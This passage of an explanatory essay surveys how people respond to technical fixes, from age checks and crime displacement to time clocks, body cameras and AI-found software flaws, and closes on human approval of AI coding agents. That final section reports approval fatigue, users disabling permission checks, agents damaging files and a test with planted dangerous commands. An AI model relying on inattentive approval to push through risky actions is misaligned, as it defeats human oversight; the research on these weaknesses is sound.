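Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so when γ is large, the best model moves little as the data shift. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the house-price example, with the usual squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved everywhere, and the paper shows that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold.

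People sometimes react in the opposite direction to a prediction, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts heavy traffic there. Suppose the next count of cars, in thousands, is 22 − 1.2 × the current forecast, and the app uses each count as its next forecast. A forecast of 10 would be accurate, but a forecast of 8 leads to 12.4, then 7.12, then about 13.5, and the swings grow. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier rounds as well makes a wider range of problems settle. If the app instead forecasts the average of its last two counts, the forecasts after 8 and 12.4 are about 9.8, 8.7, 10.9 and 10.2, and they close in on 10.

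A model can stop changing when it is retrained and still be a poor one. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) defines the stable point as the model that best fits the data it produces. A crime forecast could meet this definition if police patrol most heavily where the forecast is high and therefore record more offences there. The forecast would look accurate, and retraining it on those records would not reveal the problem.

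### Age checks on pornography sites

Restrictions lead to displacement, the movement of a blocked behaviour to another place, time, method or service. Online age checks are a good test of this because the alternatives are easy to reach and researchers can measure where people go. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to use effective age checks to keep children out. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, counted over 69 million completed checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

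Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The real fall was probably smaller, because the data miss some people who use a virtual private network (VPN), and the number of people using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. People use VPNs for many other reasons, and the figures don't show how many of the new users are children. About 5 percent of children told Ofcom that they had got round an effective age check in the past year, though some children may not admit this.

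Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8 percent of them visited a pornography site. Almost nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left. Half of these children visited only sites with checks, while the other half also visited sites without them. Sites without checks made up 47 percent of all the sites the children visited. Only five children visited pornography sites both before and after the rules took effect. Their visits to Pornhub, which had introduced checks, fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. Five children are too few to establish much, but the pattern fits Ofcom's conclusion that checks work on the sites that use them properly and not yet across the sector.

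The sites responded too. An age check costs only about 6 pence, but a site that introduces one loses visitors and advertising income. Ofcom followed 17 sites without checks, and ten of them gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. So each site that complies makes it more profitable for the others not to comply. Among the 200 or so most popular sites, about 90 percent of the busier ones had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited. Enforcement has reduced this advantage in some cases. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services then introduced checks or blocked British users.

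American data give a better estimate of the offset. Since 2023, 25 states have passed age verification laws, and Pornhub responded by blocking all users, including adults, in most of them. Its two largest competitors ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) compared states before and after these changes, using the browsing records of about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. People kept another 30 by evading the blocks and moved 10 to sites that had not complied, while the remaining 10 disappeared.

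The blocks would have removed 50 hours if users had accepted them, so the users' response gives an offset of 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Including the sites that ignored the law raises the offset to 1 − 10/100, or 0.9, because full compliance by sites and users would have removed all 100 hours. Readers can't interpret an offset for a law like this without knowing whose responses it includes.

The British and American results are hard to compare. Brown and colleagues measured time spent and could still track people who used a VPN, whereas the British figure counts visitors and misses some of those who use one. The American panel also included only adults, whom the laws were never meant to stop. The researchers argue that 18- to 24-year-olds are a reasonable guide to teenagers, but a 15-year-old may have less money, less privacy and more determination. The panel's records also exclude private browsing.

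Search data show the same movement but could easily make it look bigger, because people who already visit a site regularly have less need to search for it. *Age verification and public adaptation* found that searches for a major site that ignored the American laws rose by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPN services by 23.6 percent. By comparison, 10 extra hours on top of 50 is a 20 percent rise in time spent on sites that did not comply.

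### Social media

Results for social media have been weaker. The overall share of British children who came across harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Some large platforms guess users' ages from their activity instead of asking for proof, and Ofcom suspects these systems have missed many children. The three most popular dating apps do check ages, but 12 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of them in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the rules began, though both samples were small.

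Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the rule took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to the regulator's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) described earlier research by the same regulator that found a much larger drop in account holding, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, so the size of the fall is still uncertain.

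When the eSafety Commissioner asked children why they still had social media accounts, the most common answer, from about half, was that the platform had not yet asked their age. Another 18 percent said that it had guessed their age wrong. More than a third had done something to evade the rule, and the regulator thinks the figure might have been higher if more children had needed to. Most of the shortfall so far therefore seems to come from platforms failing to apply the restriction, which would reduce its direct effect, rather than from children evading it. Better enforcement would increase the direct effect and probably evasion as well. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*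 (2026).

Some use had already shifted to other services. Children used messaging services and online games more often than before, and the share using Pinterest, which the rule didn't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. Parents also knew less about their children's use, a drawback that a count of closed accounts wouldn't measure. Among all parents, the share unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

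Social pressure to use social media, however, seemed to ease. Before the rule, 85 percent of children agreed that most kids their age used social media, and three months later 74 percent did. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Many teenagers want an account mainly because their friends have one, so each account that closes could make having one less attractive. If that continues, people's responses will add to the rule's benefit. Three months is too short to tell, and most children reported that the rule had made no difference to them.

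### Labels on AI-made content

Labelling content as AI-generated judges it without restricting anyone, and both readers and publishers can react to the label. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes similar requirements. Several large platforms had already promised to label such material.

Labels on AI-generated content make readers more careful, as intended, but not very selectively. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made a headline seem less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether or not AI had actually written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. Labels may do even less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling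 Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that AI had written the arguments made no significant difference, although nearly all of those told believed the label.

Readers may also take the absence of a label as a sign that content is genuine. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this for fact-checking. Without any warnings, people were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When half of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 percent of those and 36.2 percent of the rest. The warnings would have cut sharing by 6.9 percentage points overall if people had treated unmarked headlines as before. The actual cut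 was about 3.7 points, so the extra sharing of unmarked headlines offset about 47 percent of the expected cut. If both effects stayed the same size regardless of how many headlines carried warnings, total sharing would rise whenever fewer than about 32 percent of false headlines carried one. The real threshold should be lower, because people who rarely see a warning probably read less into its absence.

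AI labels seem to have a similar side effect. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe about claims that came with pictures. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, but they also made people less likely to believe true claims with such images. People also found false claims with real photographs more credible when labels were in use. This can happen even if every label is correct, because a real photograph with a misleading caption gets no AI label.

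Incomplete labelling makes the problem worse. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put about 500 AI-generated test posts on major platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled only around 30 percent of them. People who publish deceptive images have the most to gain from avoiding labels, so the labelled share of harmful content is probably lower. The experiments on readers were all surveys, though, and people scrolling through a feed may not notice labels, which would make both the benefit and the side effect smaller.

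### Crime that moves, and crime that doesn't

Criminologists have long studied displacement. A common objection to locks, cameras and better street lighting is that burglars will go to the next street. West Germany accidentally tested displacement in 1980, when it began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse seldom has a helmet with him, so the police could easily spot him. Motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds over the next six years, as Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) reported in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*. The rise in car thefts was only a small fraction of the drop in motorcycle thefts, even though a thief who wanted transport could have taken a car.

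Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for displacement, in which crime moves rather than stops, and 26 percent of the checks found it. In 27 percent, crime also fell in nearby areas or among offences that the measure had not targeted. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented, and in those the displacement was usually smaller.

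Offenders may stay away from neighbouring streets because they don't know exactly where the extra patrols or cameras end. A burglar who moved to another area would also have to work on unfamiliar streets and travel farther to get home. Strategic classification likewise predicts that people adapt only when the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Someone blocked from a website can try another in a few seconds, and he finds out at once whether it has a check. This fits the finding that the offset reached 0.8 for American adults but was much lower for German motorcycle thieves.

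Later reviews of policing have mostly supported Guerette and Bowers. *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies and found that concentrating police on the worst streets was more likely to reduce crime in nearby areas than to push crime into them. But such studies usually look for displaced crime within a few blocks, so they may miss offenders who travel further or switch to a different offence.

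In the largest experiment, researchers worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found that property crime in particular seemed to move to nearby streets, and they could rule out a fall of more than 2 to 3 percent in total crime. Homicides and rapes fell by about 5 percent across the city, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. Theft may move more readily than violence because thieves can look for money on another street, while a fight that patrols prevent may never happen.

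## What organisations do with a new tool

A lock can stop a burglar even when nobody is watching it, but many technical fixes work only if people act. When a time clock records a nurse's absence, the record has no effect until someone with power over her pay reads it and acts on it. Some of these fixes produce information, such as a video of an arrest or a list of security flaws, while others let people do something, such as cook with less smoke. Both kinds need people who are willing and able to use them, and who keep using them after their promoters have left.

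The offset is hard to apply to a tool that only produces information. A time clock has no direct effect on attendance, so all of its benefit comes from people changing their behaviour in response. A more useful question is who has to act on the record and what that person gains or loses by acting.

### Technology as an amplifier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama (2011) argued in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that the same tool succeeds in one place and fails in another because technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do. A tool therefore achieves a lot in a competent and well-meaning organisation and almost nothing where people lack the skill or will to use it, and it helps a corrupt official do more harm. Toyama cites research by Mark Warschauer, who found that computers improved teaching in well-run schools but had no effect, or a bad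 one, in schools that were struggling with the basics.

Toyama also concluded that new technology tends to widen the gap between rich and poor. Richer people can buy more of it, have more education and better connections to use with it, and are more likely to want the things that reformers hope it will provide. He imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer identical computers and one day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, and because the computers are identical, they can't explain the difference.

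A reply in Boston Review pointed out that most technology projects also fail in Silicon Valley, where people have plenty of skill and motivation. A high failure rate in poor countries is therefore weak evidence about what caused the failures. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can attribute a failed project to somebody's lack of commitment. A fair test would give similar tools to different institutions and compare the results. Two experiments in the same Indian district come close to this.

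### Time clocks for nurses

In Udaipur, a rural district of Rajasthan, government health centres were closed 56 percent of the time in 2002 and 2003, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt by a local charity, Seva Mandir, and the district government to reduce these absences. Nurses had to sign a register three times a day and stamp it with a password-protected machine that printed the date and time. If a nurse missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, the government would dock her pay for each absence. If she did so again in a second month, she would face suspension.

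The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they randomly picked 33 centres with a single nurse for monitoring on Mondays and used 39 others as a comparison. The second covered other centres that had an additional nurse on a yearly contract. Seva Mandir monitored her three days a week at 16 of these centres, and 12 served as a comparison. Field workers measured the results through unannounced visits.

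The scheme worked very well at first. From May to October 2006, the single nurses were present on 59 percent of monitored Mondays, against 30 percent in the comparison centres. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. The additional nurses also attended much more often than their comparison group at first, but this difference had disappeared by July 2007.

Seva Mandir's records show how the scheme failed. As nurses came to work less often, the records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly on other duties, and more days with a broken machine, but no increase in absences. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir openly that they would do this. A nurse had to be at the centre to receive a new machine, so if she stayed at home after hers broke, she could go unmonitored for weeks.

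The exempt days mattered more, because a nurse could not claim them without help from her supervisors at the local health centre, who were supposed to check each one. The number of official meetings had not risen, but nurses were reporting more "surveys" and "immunization work" in the villages, which nobody could verify. Either the supervisors were assigning this work, knowing that it amounted to a day off, or they were accepting invented excuses. They refused to show the researchers their own lists.

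Banerjee and colleagues think the officials chose the easiest course. The idea had come from the head of the district, so the health administration could hardly refuse it, and publicly cancelling a rule that asked nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing. But the nurses complained to the health officials, not to the head of the district. By approving excuses, the officials could satisfy the nurses and still comply on paper.

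Patients might have objected, but few people used the centres. Even in the good months, a centre had on average less than one patient at any given time, and better staff attendance did not bring in more. Most people had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers. So the scheme had produced little health care even while it raised staff attendance, and nobody outside the administration had much reason to defend it.

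### Cameras for teachers

Seva Mandir also ran about 150 small village schools in Udaipur, each with one teacher and around 20 pupils. In August 2003, 44 percent of the teachers were absent when inspectors visited. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied a trial in which the charity gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools, while 56 others went on as before. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two photos were taken at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

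Pay then followed from a formula. For a teacher who worked more than 10 days in a month, it was

pay in rupees = 500 + 50 × (days worked − 10)

and for anyone who worked less it was 500. At 20 days this came to 1,000 rupees, which was what teachers without cameras received however often they came.

Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time and teachers without them 42 percent. After one year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a modest gain. They were also more likely to move on to regular primary schools. When the researchers returned after four years, teacher attendance was 72 percent in the camera schools and 61 percent in the other schools, so the gap had roughly halved.

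Duflo and colleagues used the pay formula to test whether the money or the daily recording had changed the teachers' behaviour. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st could work ten at most that month, so he would earn 500 rupees whether or not he came for the rest of it. On the first of the next month, each day could again count towards a bonus. Teachers in this position became noticeably more likely to come to work when the new month began, while teachers who had already been earning the bonus did not. The researchers estimated that the money alone could account for the whole difference between the two groups of schools.

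The nurse trial also supports this. After the penalties lapsed, attendance fell to the level of the comparison group, even though the machines were still recording.

| | Nurses | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Stamped register | Dated photographs |
| Who judged excuses | The nurse's own supervisors | Seva Mandir |
| Who paid the salary | The health administration | Seva Mandir |
| Attendance at first | 59% against 30% | 79% against 58% |
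| Attendance later | 43% against 43% | 72% against 61% |

(The first figure in each pair is for monitored staff. For nurses these are Mondays in single-nurse centres, and for teachers "at first" means the first 30 months.)

The most important difference is probably who controlled the pay. Seva Mandir wanted its teachers in school, and it collected the film and paid the salaries itself. For the nurses, it could only send its records to officials who had reasons to ignore them. J-PAL, the research centre that Banerjee and Duflo helped to found, concludes in *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* that supervisors will quickly undermine such a scheme if they have any discretion over how to apply it.

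The incentives also differed. The teachers earned something for each extra day they worked, whereas the nurses only had to avoid missing more than half of their days. The teachers had short contracts and little political influence, which could have made them easier to discipline. But the additional nurses were on yearly contracts, and the scheme stopped working for them as well.

Both results fit Toyama's main claim, since similar devices lasted where the employer wanted them to work and failed where it did not. They fit his claim about widening gaps less well. Attendance rose by 24 percentage points among teachers who had scored below the median on a skills test and by 15 points among higher scorers, bringing both groups to 78 percent. A tool can apparently narrow gaps between people when a determined institution uses it for that purpose.

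The nurse trial also shows how hard it is to judge an institution's intentions in advance. The district's chief medical officer had announced the penalties himself, and the first pay deductions took place. Anyone assessing the administration's commitment in the summer of 2006 would have rated it highly.

### Police body cameras

American police departments bought body cameras after a series of police killings, several of which bystanders had filmed. Supporters expected officers to use less force if they knew they were on camera. The Washington, DC, police department agreed to test this as it introduced the cameras in 2015 and 2016. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months.

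They found no detectable effect on anything they measured. Their best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers with cameras, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public and arrests for disorderly conduct did not change significantly either.

The trial may have found no effect because officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. If the cameras had made both groups more careful, comparing them would not have shown it. But force and complaints did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived. Another possible reason is that people were already filming officers on their phones. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when fewer people are filming, and again found no effect.

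Officers in Washington turned their cameras on. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department had at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. If something was missing, it was probably in what happened to the footage afterwards. The trial could not test this, because everyone in it worked under the same system of supervision and discipline.

Reviews of many such studies are slightly more favourable. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 of them and found 17 percent fewer complaints against officers with cameras. Force fell by 7 percent on average, which could easily be chance. Cameras seemed more likely to reduce force where officers had little say over when to record. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy group, a later analysis found a larger reduction in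 force, 9.6 percent, mainly because it added one study with a large effect.

It is unclear whether fewer complaints are good news. Officers may be behaving better, people may be making fewer false accusations, or some people with genuine grievances may decide they would lose against a video. Lum and colleagues note that many officers come to like the cameras because they expect the footage to protect them from unfair complaints.

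The most direct test of amplification is *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. In the two studies where officers had volunteered, force and complaints fell by 31 percent. Where taking part was compulsory, they fell by 8 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both studies of volunteers were randomised trials that compared volunteers who received cameras with volunteers who did not. Toyama would predict the larger fall among volunteers, since volunteering is a sign of motivation that researchers can observe beforehand. However, only two studies involved volunteers, and the difference between their results and the rest was not statistically significant.

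There is better evidence on what departments do with the recordings. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked at 79 police killings from June 2022 that had body camera footage. A year and a half later, the police had released it in 33 cases. New York's department had promised to publish footage of critical incidents within 30 days, but over three years it did so for two out of 380. It also let officers facing a complaint watch the video before giving their account.

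Three years before he murdered George Floyd, the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on the necks of a woman and a 14-year-old boy in separate incidents. Body cameras recorded both incidents and his supervisors had access to the videos, but they cleared him.

The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) found gaps at every stage of the city's programme. The police could find no footage for 36 percent of more than 12,000 sampled incidents, though this probably overstates the number of violations, because officers do not have to record every type of call. The department took an average of 133 working days to decide whether to grant a public request for footage. In the months the Comptroller sampled, more than half of the monthly self-inspections required of precincts were missing.

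The footage can still be useful. Police Professional's *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* mentions recent evidence that investigators uphold more complaints when there is a recording. In Cincinnati in 2015, video showed that an officer had lied about a fatal shooting, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The prosecutors were outside the police department and had both the recording and the power to act on it.

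### Cookstoves that passed the laboratory test

Even a committed organisation can fail if its tool needs steady effort from people who don't value the tool much. About a third of the world's population cooks with wood, dung or coal, and the smoke contributes to millions of deaths a year. Engineers have designed cheap mud stoves that enclose the fire and send the smoke up a chimney. In laboratory tests, these stoves reduce smoke and fuel use.

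In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) followed 2,600 households in the Indian state of Orissa for four years. Gram Vikas, a charity with a good record in sanitation, supplied stoves almost free, trained people to use them and offered help with repairs. A public lottery in each village determined whether a household received its stove at the start, after about two years or at the end.

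In the first year, the women who did most of the cooking had 7.5 percent less carbon monoxide in their breath, a smaller reduction than in laboratory-style tests. From the second year on, the researchers detected no difference. They also found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. Households with the new stoves burned as much wood as the others and spent more time on repairs.

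The reason was that families kept their old stoves and cooked most of their meals on them. In the early years, the programme added only 3.5 meals a week cooked on an improved stove in good condition, about a quarter of a household's meals. By the third year this had fallen to 1.8 meals, as chimneys clogged and stoves cracked. If smoke fell in proportion to those meals, households would have lost 75 percent of the laboratory benefit at first and about 87 percent by the third year.

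A trial in Guatemala used stoves that cost $100 to $150 instead of $12.50. Better upkeep meant that field workers inspected the stoves every week and arranged repairs, so the programme depended on regular visits to every kitchen as well as on the technology. Hanna and colleagues describe the trial's effects on health as mixed, and regard them as an upper limit on what such stoves could do in ordinary use.

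Toyama's theory can explain the Orissa result only if it covers everyone whose effort the fix requires. Gram Vikas had the skill and motivation, but the households had other uses for their time, and many people in such villages care little about the health effects of smoke.

A short trial can miss a tool's later failure. The stoves reduced smoke for about a year and the time clocks worked for about six months, so both would have looked successful in an early evaluation.

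### Vaccines and reading lessons

The best argument for technical fixes is that some of them ask very little of the institutions that deliver them. In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, two American scholars of science policy, proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for recognising such fixes. They hoped, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains, to help governments decide where to invest and what to expect. In plain terms, a technological fix is likely to succeed when:

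1. The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that leads from the problem to the solution.
2. People can judge whether it has worked by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research can concentrate on improving a standard technique that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Hill recounts in *Three rules for technological fixes* that both have been studied extensively, but the research has produced much more progress in vaccination.

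A vaccine meets the first rule because it works in much the same way whoever injects it. A bored nurse in a badly run clinic can protect a child about as well as an excellent nurse, provided the vaccine has stayed cold and she gives the right dose. The results of a reading method, by contrast, depend on the teacher's skill, the size of the class, how often the child comes to school and whether anyone reads to her at home. A method that succeeds with enthusiastic teachers in one town may have no effect in the next.

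The second rule also favours vaccines, because doctors can count cases of measles. Educators can test reading, but they disagree about what to test, and a school can raise its scores by drilling pupils for the exam. The third rule favours vaccines too, because researchers can make one that lasts longer or survives heat, and clinics everywhere can adopt it without changing much else. Teaching has no shared core that researchers can improve piece by piece.

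The rules fit the trials in this section fairly well. Time clocks and body cameras fail the first rule because nothing in either device links the record to a consequence. Body cameras also do badly on the second, because a fall in complaints can mean several things. The cookstove has clear measures of success and engineers can keep improving it, but its effect depends on someone cleaning the chimney. The teachers' pay formula supplied much of the link that their camera lacked, because nobody had to decide each month whether to punish an absence.

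That trial also suggests that pessimism about education has limits. It raised test scores by giving pupils a teacher in the room on more days, without any advance in teaching methods. A technique can help in a field that fails all three rules if it deals with one narrow obstacle.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the three rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them. This seems right, because people may still not accept a technology that passes all three. Vaccines are now the clearest example. The measles vaccine is easy to get in the United States and worked in those who had taken it, but the outbreak that began in West Texas in January 2025 spread mostly among unvaccinated people.

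Suppose a vaccine protects 97 percent of the people who receive it. If 95 percent of children receive it, about 92 percent are protected, but if 80 percent do, the same vaccine protects only about 78 percent. With a disease as contagious as measles, the difference is larger than it looks, because health officials generally aim for about 95 percent coverage to stop outbreaks from spreading.

The first rule holds for each injection but not for a vaccination programme, which also needs parents to agree. The second rule is also weaker than it seems, because even if doctors agree on how to count cases and side effects, that won't persuade a parent who distrusts the people doing the counting. Research on the vaccine can help a little, for instance by reducing the number of doses, and so how often a parent has to decide, but it can't do much about the distrust. A successful programme may even make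 refusal more likely, since parents who have never seen measles have less reason to fear it.

Vaccines are still much more robust than most of the tools described here. If one family refuses, other vaccinated children keep most of their protection. By contrast, once a few health officials in Udaipur stopped enforcing the penalties, the scheme stopped working for every nurse under them. The evidence supports Weinberg's preference for fixes that take one decision over fixes that need constant good behaviour.

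### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software security is a recent, large-scale example of the same problem. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public, to search for flaws that attackers could exploit. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and much of the internet relies on.

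The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. The figures below cover flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They come from Anthropic's May 2026 update, as quoted by longform.social, and from eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

| Stage reached by May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
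| Assessed by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed reports described real flaws, so false alarms were not the main difficulty. But someone still had to assess each report, and more than two-thirds were waiting for this. A maintainer then has to understand the flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it, and users have to install it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

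By May, maintainers had patched about 14 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. That figure probably understates their work, because many still had time left in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and some patches are released without an announcement.

Anthropic's later figures are hard to interpret. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the company's published ledger of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies. The ledger still covered only a small fraction of the findings. VulnCheck did not dispute that AI tools are very good at finding flaws.

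Anthropic itself wrote, in a passage quoted by devtake, that progress used to be limited by finding flaws and is now limited by "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch". If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month, but reviewers can verify only 300 and maintainers can patch only 100, then 100 get fixed. A model that finds twice as many flaws would not change that, but helping maintainers patch 200 would double the number fixed. Toyama's multiplication overstates the value of better tools here, because it implies that a better tool always achieves more if people have some capacity to use it.

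The 90-day deadline puts further pressure on small projects. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek. A lone maintainer might have dozens to fix and, working on them one at a time, would finish about six before the deadline. Publishing the rest would warn users but also show attackers where to look. Keeping them secret is risky too, because Anthropic expects many other companies to have equally capable models soon, and some people using those models may find the same flaws.

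Large software companies have coped much better. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic. These companies employ security engineers and lose customers if their products are unsafe. Open-source maintainers may care just as much, but few have a paid team.

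AI models can write patches as well as find flaws, which should relieve part of the bottleneck. Maintainers still have to decide whether to trust each patch, and under a heavy load they may start accepting patches without reading them, as users do when an AI agent asks them to approve one action after another.

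## People who are asked to supervise AI systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve anything risky. For example, a coding agent that is about to delete a folder shows its user the command and waits for approval. Governments do something similar when they let an algorithm recommend whom to release before trial but have a judge decide.

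Asking a person to approve an AI system's requests prevents a mistake only if the person looks at the request, can tell a good one from a bad one, has time to think and is free to refuse. If each condition held four times out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time.

Repeated requests for approval make people worse at supervising an AI system. After fifty harmless requests, people expect the next to be harmless too and stop checking. Once they stop following the work, they are less able to judge a command because they have less idea what it is for. Each request also takes a few more seconds. Every refusal delays the work, so it becomes awkward to keep refusing, especially for someone whose earlier refusals turned out to be unnecessary.

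### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

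A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a user should refuse 10 of every 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of the 1,000, and one who never read them would approve all of them. A user who approves 97 percent is refusing 30 requests, at least 20 of them harmless, and may still be missing all 10 bad ones. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less careful, or that the agent got better at proposing commands they wanted.

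How people set up their tools is more informative. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

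*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned off approval prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information, so closer attention to it would not have helped much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

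*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he wasn't going to read anything. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. People probably understate their own carelessness in surveys. But 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which suggests that many of them are reviewing selectively rather than giving up on review.

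### Testing people with a dangerous command

To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked.

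The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, and this blocked 937, or 89 percent. The company's figures for where the two disagreed give the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
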